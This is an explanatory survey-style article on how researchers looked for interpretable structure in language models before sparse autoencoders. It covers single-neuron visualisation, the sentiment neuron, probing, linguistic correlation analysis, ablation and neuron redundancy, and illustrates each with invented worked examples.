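# Finding interpretable structure in language models before sparse autoencoders: the methods and their limits

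## What researchers were looking for inside language models

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for words in a text. GPT models predict the next word, while BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts missing words. To compute these probabilities, a model produces thousands of intermediate numbers for every word. These numbers result from training, and no engineer assigns them meanings, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. This work is called interpretability.

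Since late 2023, the usual tool for finding interpretable structure in language models has been the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers using a long list of learned patterns. Researchers had worked on the problem since the mid-2010s with a wider mix of methods. They inspected individual internal numbers by eye, trained classifiers on them, switched off parts of the network, grouped similar words and factorised matrices. In each case they were looking for a piece of the network's internal state that corresponds to something a person can name, but they disagreed about what kind of piece that should be.

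### How a token becomes a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer of the network then adds another vector to it.

A layer has two parts. The attention block contains several attention heads side by side. Each head takes a weighted mixture of the vectors of the tokens in the text and adds the result to the vector of the token at hand, which is how "bank" in "river bank" ends up with a different vector from "bank" in "bank loan". The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token alone. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its step roughly as follows:

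x_new = x + g(x · W_in) · W_out

Here x is the token's vector, W_in and W_out are tables of weights learned in training, and g is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. (The equation omits a rescaling step, which early models such as BERT perform after each block and newer ones before it.) The numbers g(x · W_in) are the MLP activations. Each activation multiplies one row of W_out, so the block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Every block adds its output to x, and this running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

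An activation is any one of these numbers for a given token, and the activations at one place together form an activation vector, or representation. Researchers define "neuron" less consistently. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021, revised 2022), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi use it for one coordinate of any component's output, so a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons at its output and 64 in each attention head. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for the values just after a nonlinearity, which in a transformer means the MLP activations. The wider sense suits the older literature better, but it omits an important detail, the neuron's location in the network.

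### Four candidates for the unit that means something

In this literature, a concept is a property of the text that a person can name. Examples in the survey by Sajjad and colleagues include words that end in "ed" and names of cities. The invented activations below show how a layer with only three neurons might respond to the sentence "Ana left Rome in May and reached Oslo in June".

| Word | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
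|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| May | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| reached | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| June | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Neuron A is active only on the two verbs, so it looks like a past-tense neuron. A single neuron, which is one column of the table, is the simplest candidate for a meaningful unit.

Cities are harder to pick out. Neuron B is positive for cities and months, and neuron C for cities and the person, so neither responds only to cities. But the sum of the two is 4 for Rome, 6 for Oslo and at most 2 for every other word. A weighted combination of neurons like this one is called a direction, and how far a word's vector extends along it is used to measure the concept's strength. Researchers usually find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a labelled concept (city or not city) from activation vectors.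 If the probe is linear, its weights are the direction. Ferrando and colleagues trace the idea of concepts as directions to word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, in which subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector near "Paris".

Researchers can also compare the rows instead of the columns. Rome's row is closest to Oslo's, the two verbs are close together, as are the two months, and Ana's row is not close to any other. On this view the unit is a cluster, a group of words whose vectors are near one another. Researchers can find clusters without labelling the words first, but they then have to look at each cluster and decide what its words have in common.

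The fourth candidate is a dictionary, a list of directions from which every row can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of a few entries. Four entries are enough for this table: (1, 0, 0) for past tense, (0, 1, 1) for cities, (0, 2, −1) for months and (0, −1, 2) for the person. Oslo's row is three times the cities entry, and June's is twice the months entry. In a real model, a token's vector would mix several entries. The dictionary has four directions for only three neurons, so some of the directions have to overlap. The hypothesis that real models also use overlapping directions to store more concepts than they have neurons is called superposition.

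With a bigger table, the four answers are no longer the same, and researchers still haven't settled on one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, centers on which unit of analysis is right and compares single neurons with the alternatives. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that "feature" can refer to different things in different papers, which makes results hard to compare.

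### Why some coordinates have a better claim than others

Rotating the axes A, B and C would lose no information and would preserve every distance between words, so it is unclear why the original axes should mean anything.

Whether the individual coordinates of an intermediate vector are special depends on what the network does next. If the network only multiplies an input x by one weight matrix and then another, x · W₁ · W₂, the intermediate coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the intermediate vector by a matrix O and undoing the rotation in the next step leaves the output unchanged, because x · W₁ · O · O⁻¹ · W₂ = x · W₁ · W₂. A nonlinearity between the two steps removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotated vector would give a different result. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. Ferrando and colleagues conclude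 that neurons after a nonlinearity are more likely to be individually meaningful.

The MLP activations have a privileged basis, but the residual stream in principle does not, because everything that reads from it or writes to it does so through a matrix multiplication. The 768 neurons at the output of a BERT-base layer are coordinates of the residual stream, so the architecture gives little reason to expect any single one of them to represent a concept.

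In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although in theory the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates in a typical layer showed extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should be about 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary. It was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same vectors at random. They then trained models with random rotations built in between the residual stream and the layers. These did as well as the original, so the network does not need the special coordinates. After ruling out layer normalisation and rounding error, they tentatively attributed the effect to Adam,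 the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In a very small model, with 12 million parameters, the special coordinates appeared with Adam and disappeared with plain gradient descent. Despite the small size of that model, the two experiments are a reason for caution when interpreting residual-stream neurons one at a time, because a coordinate can stand out as a result of the training algorithm and not because of anything in the language.

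### Decodable and used

If a probe reads tense from neuron A without error, then tense can be decoded from that neuron's layer, but the model may not use neuron A to predict the next verb. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the output changes.

The usual change is ablation, which sets a neuron or a direction to zero or to its average value. In the example, one would set neuron A to zero on "left" and "reached" and check whether the model becomes less likely to continue in the past tense. If it does, the model uses the neuron. Setting a neuron to zero is crude because it can push the network into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model did not use the neuron.

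Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses some requests to show the difference between decoding a behavior from activations and finding its cause. If the activations at a layer predict refusal, one may conclude that refusal is decodable there. But an earlier layer may encode some other property of the prompt that causes both the activations and the refusal, in which case editing the activations would not change whether the model refuses. They add that the literature often describes evidence of decodability in causal language, and they point to probes that have high accuracy but whose directions fail to steer the model reliably.

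Sometimes a model does use the information it encodes. Sajjad and colleagues' survey describes a 2019 study in which Bau and colleagues found a neuron in translation models that was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. By changing the neuron's value, they turned translations from the present into the past. But according to the survey, most studies left causation out of both their method and their evaluation, and whether models use what they encode was still an open issue in the field.

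### Five families of method

Sajjad and colleagues sort the work on neurons into five groups. The oldest and simplest method is visualisation, in which a researcher colours each word of a text by one neuron's activation and looks for a pattern. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues used this method to find neurons that were active inside quotation marks. Deciding what a neuron responds to in this way is subjective, and nobody can inspect a whole network by hand.

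Corpus-based methods use statistics from many texts instead of examining a single one. A researcher can start with a neuron, collect the examples that activate it most strongly, and name what they share. Kádár and colleagues did this in 2017, using the twenty five-word contexts that most strongly activated each neuron. A researcher can also start with a labelled concept and rank neurons by how well their activity coincides with it. Both approaches assess each neuron separately, so they can miss a concept that several neurons represent jointly.

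Probing-based methods train a classifier to detect a concept from all the neurons together, then rank the neurons by their weights in the classifier. This can identify groups of neurons, but it requires labelled data, finds only concepts that researchers chose beforehand, and doesn't show whether the neurons matter for the model's predictions. Causation-based methods start from the model's output. They ablate neurons, or use gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to a prediction (attribution). Ablating every possible group of neurons would take too much computation, so researchers approximate. Attribution identifies neurons that matter for a prediction but doesn't show what they encode.

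The miscellaneous family covers the remaining methods, which generate artificial sentences that maximise a neuron's activation, factorise the matrix of activations, cluster neurons that behave alike, or look for neurons that recur across separately trained models.

The survey compares all these methods on seven attributes. Scope is local if the method explains a neuron's role in one example and global if it does so across a corpus. Input and output are what the researcher puts in and gets back. Scalability is the size of the network the method can handle. "Human in the loop" means that a person must interpret the result, and supervision means that the method uses labelled data. Causation is whether the result is connected to the model's predictions.

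| Method | Scope | Input → output | Scalability | Human in the loop | Supervision | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | local | neuron → concept | low | yes | no | no |
| Corpus: from neuron to concept | global | neuron → concept | low by hand, high if automated | yes, unless automated | no | no |
| Corpus: from concept to neurons | global | concept → neurons | high | no | yes | no |
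| Probing | global | concept → neurons | high | no | yes | no |
| Ablation | both | concept or class → neurons | medium | no | no | yes |
| Attribution | local | concept or class → neurons | high | no | no | yes |
| Sentence generation | global | neuron → concept | low | yes | no | no |
| Matrix factorisation | local | neurons → neurons | low | yes | no | no |
| Clustering of neurons | global | neurons → neurons | high | yes | no | no |
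| Search across models | global | neurons → neurons | high | yes | no | no |

Outside the two causal rows, nearly every method needs a person to supply the meaning, either as labels at the start or as an interpretation at the end. The one exception is an automated search by Na and colleagues (2019), which takes candidate concepts from parsed sentences and tests them on synthetic sentences, many of them ungrammatical. Only the methods in the two causal rows give evidence about whether the model uses what they find.

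The scheme covers only neurons. The survey calls studies of what a whole representation contains "representation analysis" and treats them as a separate line of work. It discusses the search for concepts that no linguist had defined in advance mostly as future work.

### What came in late 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary by training. It takes an activation vector z, computes from it a longer list h of weights, most of them zero and none negative, and rebuilds the vector as ẑ, the sum of the dictionary's directions multiplied by those weights. Training adjusts the whole network to make this quantity small:

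loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the weights to penalize every direction in use, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A high α gives sparser lists and worse reconstructions, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes. Researchers had trained such networks on images long before, and *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites work from 2011. Their use on language models dates from the autumn of 2023. In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method mainly to the residual streams of two small models. On 4 October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a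 one-layer transformer and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

The periods before and after sparse autoencoders (SAEs) overlap. Cunningham and colleagues built on earlier reports by Sharkey and colleagues and compared their approach to that of Yun and colleagues, who had learned a sparse dictionary for a transformer's residual stream in 2021. Bricken and colleagues state that the decomposition itself is not new. Researchers also kept using the older methods. Ferrando and colleagues list probing studies of GPT-style models from 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 Joshi and colleagues still treat linear probes and ablations as everyday practice alongside SAEs.

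## Reading single neurons by eye: the sentiment neuron

Much of the early work on reading neurons by eye used recurrent networks, the usual design for language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text from left to right and updates a list of numbers at every step, and this list holds whatever the network retains of the earlier text. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common variety, the numbers are memory cells, and each cell changes by the rule

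c_new = f × c_old + i × g

Here g is new content between −1 and 1, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every step. While f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its value. In the two best-known studies, a "neuron" is one such cell.

### Colouring text by one cell

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. To read a cell, they ran the network over a passage, squeezed the cell's value at each character into the range from −1 to 1, and coloured the characters from red (−1) to blue (+1).

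Some patterns were easy to see. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. It followed line breaks, although Sajjad and colleagues describe it as tracking a word's position in the sentence. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside code comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew more active as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training could learn directly only from dependencies of up to 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on short quotations and then work on longer ones.

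They had separate evidence that the network keeps track of open brackets and its position in the line. They compared it with a model that predicts each character from counts of the 20 characters before it. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting closing brackets and the novel's line breaks, which come about every 70 characters, so it must retain some information about the opening bracket and the start of the line. But they did not change the value of any cell, so the network may get this information from somewhere other than the cells they coloured.

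The paper shows a handful of chosen cells and gives no count of the ones that made no sense. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interpretable.

### A neuron for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a neuron for whether a review is favourable, which is more abstract than visible features of the text such as quotation marks and line breaks. They trained a variant of the LSTM, with a single layer of 4,096 cells, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. One pass through these 38 billion bytes took about a month on four graphics processors. During this training, they gave the model no labels for which reviews were positive.

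They didn't set out to find a neuron. They wanted to know whether the model's representations were useful for classifying text, so they ran it over a labelled review, took the final values of all 4,096 cells and trained a linear probe to predict the label. The probe gives each cell a weight w, and its training minimises

classification error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The second term is an L1 penalty, whose strength is set by λ. It penalizes every nonzero weight, so the weights of cells that barely improve the predictions shrink to exactly zero. Radford and colleagues chose it over the more common L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, because it worked better when labels were very scarce. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the probe matched some earlier systems with a few dozen labelled examples or fewer. With the full set of labels, it reached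 91.8% accuracy, against a previous best of 90.2%.

An L1 penalty helps most when the majority of the inputs are irrelevant, so its success suggested that most cells were irrelevant to the task. When Radford and colleagues inspected how much each cell contributed, one stood out. Sajjad and colleagues credit the use of L1 for picking out specialised neurons to "Radford et al. (2019)", but the 2017 paper already contains both the penalty and the neuron.

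They then tested the neuron alone on film reviews from IMDB. They fitted a threshold and classified each review by whether the neuron's final value was above or below it.

| Classifier | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Earlier supervised system that uses sequences of up to three words | 91.87% |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 cells | 92.88% |
| Best semi-supervised system at the time | 94.09% |

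The other 4,095 cells together added only 0.58 percentage points. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single number holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), states this without hedging.

The figures show only that the other cells add little once the sentiment neuron is available. Some of those cells could still hold copies of the same information, since a copy would not improve the classifier. The paper does not report the test that would rule this out, which is to retrain the probe without the sentiment neuron and see whether its accuracy collapses.

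### Fixing the neuron to positive or negative

A probe only shows that sentiment is decodable. To see whether the model uses the neuron, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At +1, the model produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote about broken products and wasted money.

Some of the reviews that should have been negative also contained praise, and one opens with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training text, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence that the neuron controls sentiment consists of printed samples. They did not count how often the model wrote the intended sentiment, or fix the values of other cells for comparison. Still, they intervened on the neuron, a step Karpathy and colleagues did not attempt, and the positive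 and negative samples plainly differ.

The model's usefulness depended on its training text. It was trained on product reviews, which contain little about hospitality or atmosphere, while Yelp reviews are mostly about businesses, where both matter. On Yelp, a probe on all the cells levelled off after about ten labelled examples and reached 95.22% accuracy with the full dataset, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that used frequent word sequences. A blog post, *Sentiment Neuron*, reports about 93.67% accuracy on a Yelp task without any training, by counting a review as positive whenever the single neuron's value was positive. The representation did poorly on a test of how similar two image descriptions are in meaning.

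Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why sentiment ended up in one cell, but they offer two guesses. The first is that sentiment affects much of the wording of a review, so a model that tracks it can predict the next character better. The second is that the LSTM's update rule may play a part, because the gates multiply each cell separately, which gives the cells a privileged basis.

### Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most

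Colouring shows how a neuron behaves in one passage, while concept search (Sajjad and colleagues' term) finds the places in a whole corpus where a neuron is most active. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016; journal version 2017) used concept search in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* to study a network that reads image captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of the caption, and the other predicts a vector that describes the image.

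Kádár and colleagues ran every caption through the network and stored the activations in a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per word position. For each neuron, they took the 20 positions with the highest activations, along with the two or four words before each, and read these short contexts to see what they had in common. The method rests on the assumption that a high activation indicates importance.

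In the image half, one neuron's top contexts were about home electronics, such as "cables on it" and "camera parts and", and another's were about salads. Some neurons in the next-word half responded to combinations of meaning and grammar, such as a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". Looking at five-word windows revealed a neuron that responded to animals sticking out their heads.

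A person can read twenty contexts but still has to name them by hand, and the top examples can be misleading, as later work on BERT showed. The search is also limited to what the corpus contains. If a neuron responds to both food and sport, but the corpus rarely mentions them together, the strongest contexts may be about only one of them.

### Generating inputs instead of searching for them

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried to remove the dependence on a corpus. In image models, researchers can start from any picture and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase a neuron's activation, a procedure called gradient ascent. Words have no in-between values, so gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text. When Poerner and colleagues applied it to word vectors, the optimised vectors were not close to the vector of any real word.

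Their solution was to give each position in a five-word text a set of probabilities over the vocabulary and feed the network the corresponding weighted average of word vectors. Probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient ascent works on them. To stop the result from remaining a blend of many words, they used a technique called Gumbel softmax:

p = softmax((log p₀ + noise) / τ)

Here p₀ is the current set of probabilities, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. They gradually lowered the temperature τ, which moves almost all of the probability onto a single word at each position.

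They tested this on 160 randomly selected neurons in the output layers of their own version of the network that Kádár and colleagues had studied. The generated texts activated the neurons significantly more strongly than the top-activating texts in the corpus did. In the corpus, the captions that most activated neurons in the image half contained words like "a" and "and", so the neurons seemed to respond to those words. The generated texts rarely contained them, so they were probably in the captions only because captions are grammatical.

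Their best-known example is a neuron labelled "race". Its strongest context in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", which activated it at 9.45. The generated text reached 13.32 and included both "horseback" and "motocycles" (the misspelling comes from the network's vocabulary). Sajjad and colleagues describe this as a "horse racing" neuron that turned out to respond to racing in general. But the neuron is in the output layer of the next-word half, where each unit appears to hold the score for one possible next word. If so, the result shows that the network predicts "race" after words about horses or motorbikes, and it reveals little about what the hidden neurons represent. In the hidden layer, Poerner and colleagues optimised groups of neurons, partly because a single hidden neuron reaches its maximum too easily to be a useful test.

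Generated texts are also hard to read. The one for a food neuron was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", in which four of the five words name foods. Poerner and colleagues assumed that a text describes a neuron better if it activates the neuron more strongly, but it is unclear how much a neuron's response to text that nobody would write reveals about its role in ordinary text. According to Sajjad and colleagues, the method still needs a thorough evaluation on language models.

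### Five limitations of reading neurons by eye

Sajjad and colleagues list three limitations of visualisation besides its subjectivity and the human effort it requires. Visualisation works poorly for neurons that have several roles, it misses concepts that a group of neurons represents jointly, and some neurons have no pattern that a person can see.

Anyone can repeat the test of the sentiment neuron on labelled reviews and get a number, so the result does not depend on a subjective reading. Using a probe to find the neuron also meant that nobody had to look through 4,096 coloured texts. But the probe needed labelled reviews, whereas Karpathy and colleagues could notice a line-length cell without a dataset of line lengths.

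The probe on all 4,096 cells gained only 0.58 points over the one neuron, so no group of cells jointly represented sentiment much better. Researchers have made this comparison for few of the neurons they have read by eye. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead displays groups from the start, using a visual tool that describes each hidden neuron by its expected response to input words and shows clusters of neurons alongside clusters of words.

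It is less clear whether the sentiment neuron has other roles. Its final values on IMDB fall into two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews, but the paper shows its activations only on reviews. The neuron could still respond to something unrelated to sentiment in a news article or a recipe. Radford and colleagues also don't say what the other 4,095 cells represent, so the problem of unreadable neurons remains.

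### What one neuron indicates about the others

The sentiment neuron shows that training on next-character prediction alone can produce a neuron that tracks an abstract property of the text. It is poor evidence about how common such neurons are, because Radford and colleagues picked it as the most useful of 4,096 for one task. The cells that Karpathy and colleagues printed were also selected, so they are poor evidence for the same reason.

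The sentiment neuron may also be unusual. Few properties affect the wording of a product review as much as the writer's opinion does, so tracking sentiment would help the model predict text more than tracking most other concepts. Training choices can also affect whether individual neurons specialise. According to a survey by Sajjad and colleagues, a 2016 study by Li and colleagues found neurons specialised in word frequency in GloVe word vectors trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. With dropout, the same information was spread more redundantly. In *concept neurons*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, a single neuron in a byte-level LSTM was enough for a probe to identify some parts of speech but not others.

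A random sample of neurons represents a network more fairly than a search for the best neuron. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) took this approach with generated inputs, randomly sampling 10% of the neurons in each of BERT's 12 layers, which have 9,216 neurons in total.

Researchers can also measure all the neurons without identifying a concept for any one of them. Kádár and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's activation reveals about the surrounding words and how much about their grammatical relations, then used the median to describe the typical neuron in each half of their network. The next-word half's advantage over the image half was much larger for grammatical relations than for words.

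## Ranking neurons for a labelled concept: linguistic correlation analysis

Radford and colleagues noticed the sentiment neuron because it contributed far more to their probe than any other neuron. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned this observation into a general procedure, which they call linguistic correlation analysis. A researcher picks a concept for which labelled text exists, such as "verb" or "month of the year", and the procedure ranks all the network's neurons by their importance for that concept. The ranking depends heavily on how one defines importance.

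### From activations to a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues studied LSTMs trained for translation and for language modelling, in English, French and German. They ran each network over 20,000 sentences and stored the activation vector z of every word. They used standard tagging programs to label each word with its part of speech, a finer grammatical form, or a semantic category such as "location".

They then trained a linear classifier to predict a word's label from z. The classifier has one weight for each combination of neuron and label. If θ_l is the list of weights for label l, the probability of that label is

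P(l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ exp(θ_l′ · z), summed over all labels l′

and training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(correct label | z) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels. The second is the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues used, which sums the absolute values of the weights, and the third is the L2 penalty, which sums their squares. Statisticians call the combination of the two penalties an elastic net.

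Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons for a single label by the absolute value of their weights. For a whole set of labels, they start with the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of the total weight for each label, then raise the percentage step by step, adding new neurons to the list as they appear.

### Why the penalty matters when neurons are correlated

Suppose that neuron B's activation is always exactly half of neuron A's, so the two carry the same information. On a verb, A is 1 and B is 0.5, and the classifier needs a score of 5 to recognise the verb. Any weights with w_A + 0.5 × w_B = 5 give that score, and they all make the same predictions on any data, so the penalty determines which pair is chosen. The last column of this table uses λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 1.

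| Weights (w_A, w_B) | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | **5** | 25 | 50 |
| (4.5, 1) | 5.5 | 21.25 | **48.75** |
| (4, 2) | 6 | **20** | 50 |

Among the pairs that reach the required score, (5, 0) has the smallest L1 penalty, (4, 2) the smallest L2 penalty and (4.5, 1) the smallest elastic-net penalty. An L1 ranking would drop neuron B, although B is as informative as A. L2 spreads the weight over both neurons, and the elastic net keeps B on the list, well below A. Real neurons are only roughly correlated, and training balances the penalty against accuracy, but the tendencies are the same. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected a network to contain both specialised neurons and groups of neurons that share a concept.

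In the example, B gets less weight than A only because its activations are smaller. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) object to ranking by weights partly for this reason, since the weights depend on the neurons' variance, the correlations between them and the penalty. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling every neuron to the same mean and spread before training a probe, because variance differs greatly between layers.

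Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001 after trying a grid of values. This lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%. Setting λ₁ to 0.01 lowered it to about 48%.

### Testing the ranking on the classifier

To check the ranking, they kept only the neurons at the top or the bottom of the list and set the others to zero. They did this once with the trained classifier as it was and once after retraining it on the remaining neurons. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech in the translation system:

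| Neurons kept | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The large gap in the middle column is weak evidence for the ranking. The top neurons rank high because this classifier gave them large weights, so removing them must lower its accuracy. Retraining the classifier is a fairer test. After retraining, the top 10% beat the bottom 10% by 8.5 points. Even the lowest-ranked neurons contain a good deal of information about parts of speech.

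A baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag, without using the network, reaches 91.6% accuracy on this task. The classifier that uses all the neurons is only about two points better, and it is worse than the baseline in two of the twelve comparisons that Dalvi and colleagues report, both in French. A classifier could therefore get most of its accuracy by identifying the word from the activations, without detecting anything as general as "noun".

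The top-ranked neurons look sensible on inspection. One neuron had strongly positive activations on third-person present-tense verbs, such as "supports", and strongly negative activations on past forms, such as "misappropriated". Another was most active on "no", "not", "nothing", "nor" and similar words. Of the ten words that most activated a month neuron, nine were months and the other was "presidential".

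### Few neurons for months, many for nouns

Dalvi and colleagues also used the weights to measure how widely a network spreads a concept across its neurons. For each label, they counted the top neurons that together hold 25% of the total weight. Closed-class categories, which have a fixed stock of words, needed few neurons. Months of the year needed only a couple, and question adverbs such as "when" needed fewer than ten. Open-class categories, which keep gaining new words, needed many more. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen, and the semantic category "location" was also widely spread.

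Durrani and colleagues applied the elastic-net probe to pre-trained language models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) and found similar results. Few neurons represented interjections, while many represented verbs. Neurons specialised in properties of single words were more common in the lower layers, and those specialised in syntax were more common in the higher layers. Sajjad and colleagues report that the same work found linguistic information distributed across all of BERT, whereas in XLNet, another transformer, most of the neurons for a concept were in a few layers.

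The difference in neuron counts between months and nouns may reflect the size of each word class as much as the way a network organises grammar. A neuron that responds to the twelve month names is enough to recognise them, whereas a classifier for nouns has to cover thousands of words. The counts also depend on the penalty, because a larger λ₂ spreads the weight over more neurons. Dalvi and colleagues used the same penalty throughout, so the comparison between categories is more reliable than the count for any one category.

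Some neurons ranked highly for several related labels. French future-tense verbs had separate labels for singular and plural, and several of the neurons for these labels matched a single neuron for the future tense in general. Dalvi and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents a hierarchy of grammatical categories.

### The neurons that translation depends on

To find the neurons that matter for translation itself, Dalvi and colleagues used a second ranking, which needs no labels. They trained three translation systems with the same design on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another system:

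score(n) = max ρ(n, n′), over all neurons n′ in the other systems

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the activations of two neurons rise and fall together exactly. The idea is that separately trained networks will all develop the neurons the task requires.

They ablated neurons in this order and measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. When they followed the part-of-speech or semantic rankings instead, the score fell less than under the unlabelled ranking, but more than when they started from the bottom of the unlabelled ranking.

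Several of the top neurons in the ranking made without labels tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. The labelled linguistic categories were therefore not the best guide to what the translation systems relied on.

A position neuron is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero gives every word the value that normally marks the middle of the sentence, which may do more damage than removing the information would. But the size of this change is unlikely to explain the whole result, because ablating neurons in order of their variance did less harm.

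### Redundant neurons

The bottom 10% of neurons could support an accuracy of 80.6% because networks store much of their information in more than one place. In a 2020 study that Sajjad and colleagues summarise, Dalvi and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons in pre-trained transformers and grouped the ones that behaved alike. They counted all but one neuron in each group as redundant, and found that 85% of the neurons across the network were redundant by this measure.

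They also looked at redundancy for particular tasks. When a researcher trains a new classifier on the activations of an unchanged model, the classifier doesn't need at least 92% of the neurons as inputs. For several tasks, fewer than 10% of the neurons were enough to keep more than 97% of the performance, and the computation ran up to 6.2 times as fast. These results don't show that the unused neurons could be deleted from the model itself without harm.

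With this much redundancy, there is probably no single correct ranking. If ten neurons are near copies of one another, a ranking that puts one of them first is no better than a ranking that puts another first.

### Three other scores

The simplest alternative does without a classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call it Probeless. For each value z of a grammatical attribute, such as singular or plural, they calculate q(z), the average activation vector of the words with that value. A neuron's score is its entry in

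r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over pairs of values z and z′

With two values, this is the difference between two averages. It takes little computation, but a neuron can get a large score just because its activations are large.

Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), turn both the neuron and the concept into lists of yes and no. The neuron's list, or mask, records for each input whether its activation is above a threshold, and the concept's mask records whether the concept is present. The score is the intersection over union of the two masks:

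IoU = (inputs where both are "yes") / (inputs where at least one is "yes")

The threshold can be the value that a neuron exceeds on only 0.5% of inputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the threshold can be zero for ReLU neurons.

Both scores are easy to calculate for the invented sentence about Ana's journey from Rome to Oslo if the concept is "city" and the threshold is 1.

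| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on Rome and Oslo | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average on the other five words | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Difference of averages | 1 | 1.5 | **2.7** |
| Words above the threshold | left, reached | Rome, May, Oslo, June | Ana, Rome, Oslo |
| Mask overlap with cities | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | **2/3 = 0.67** |

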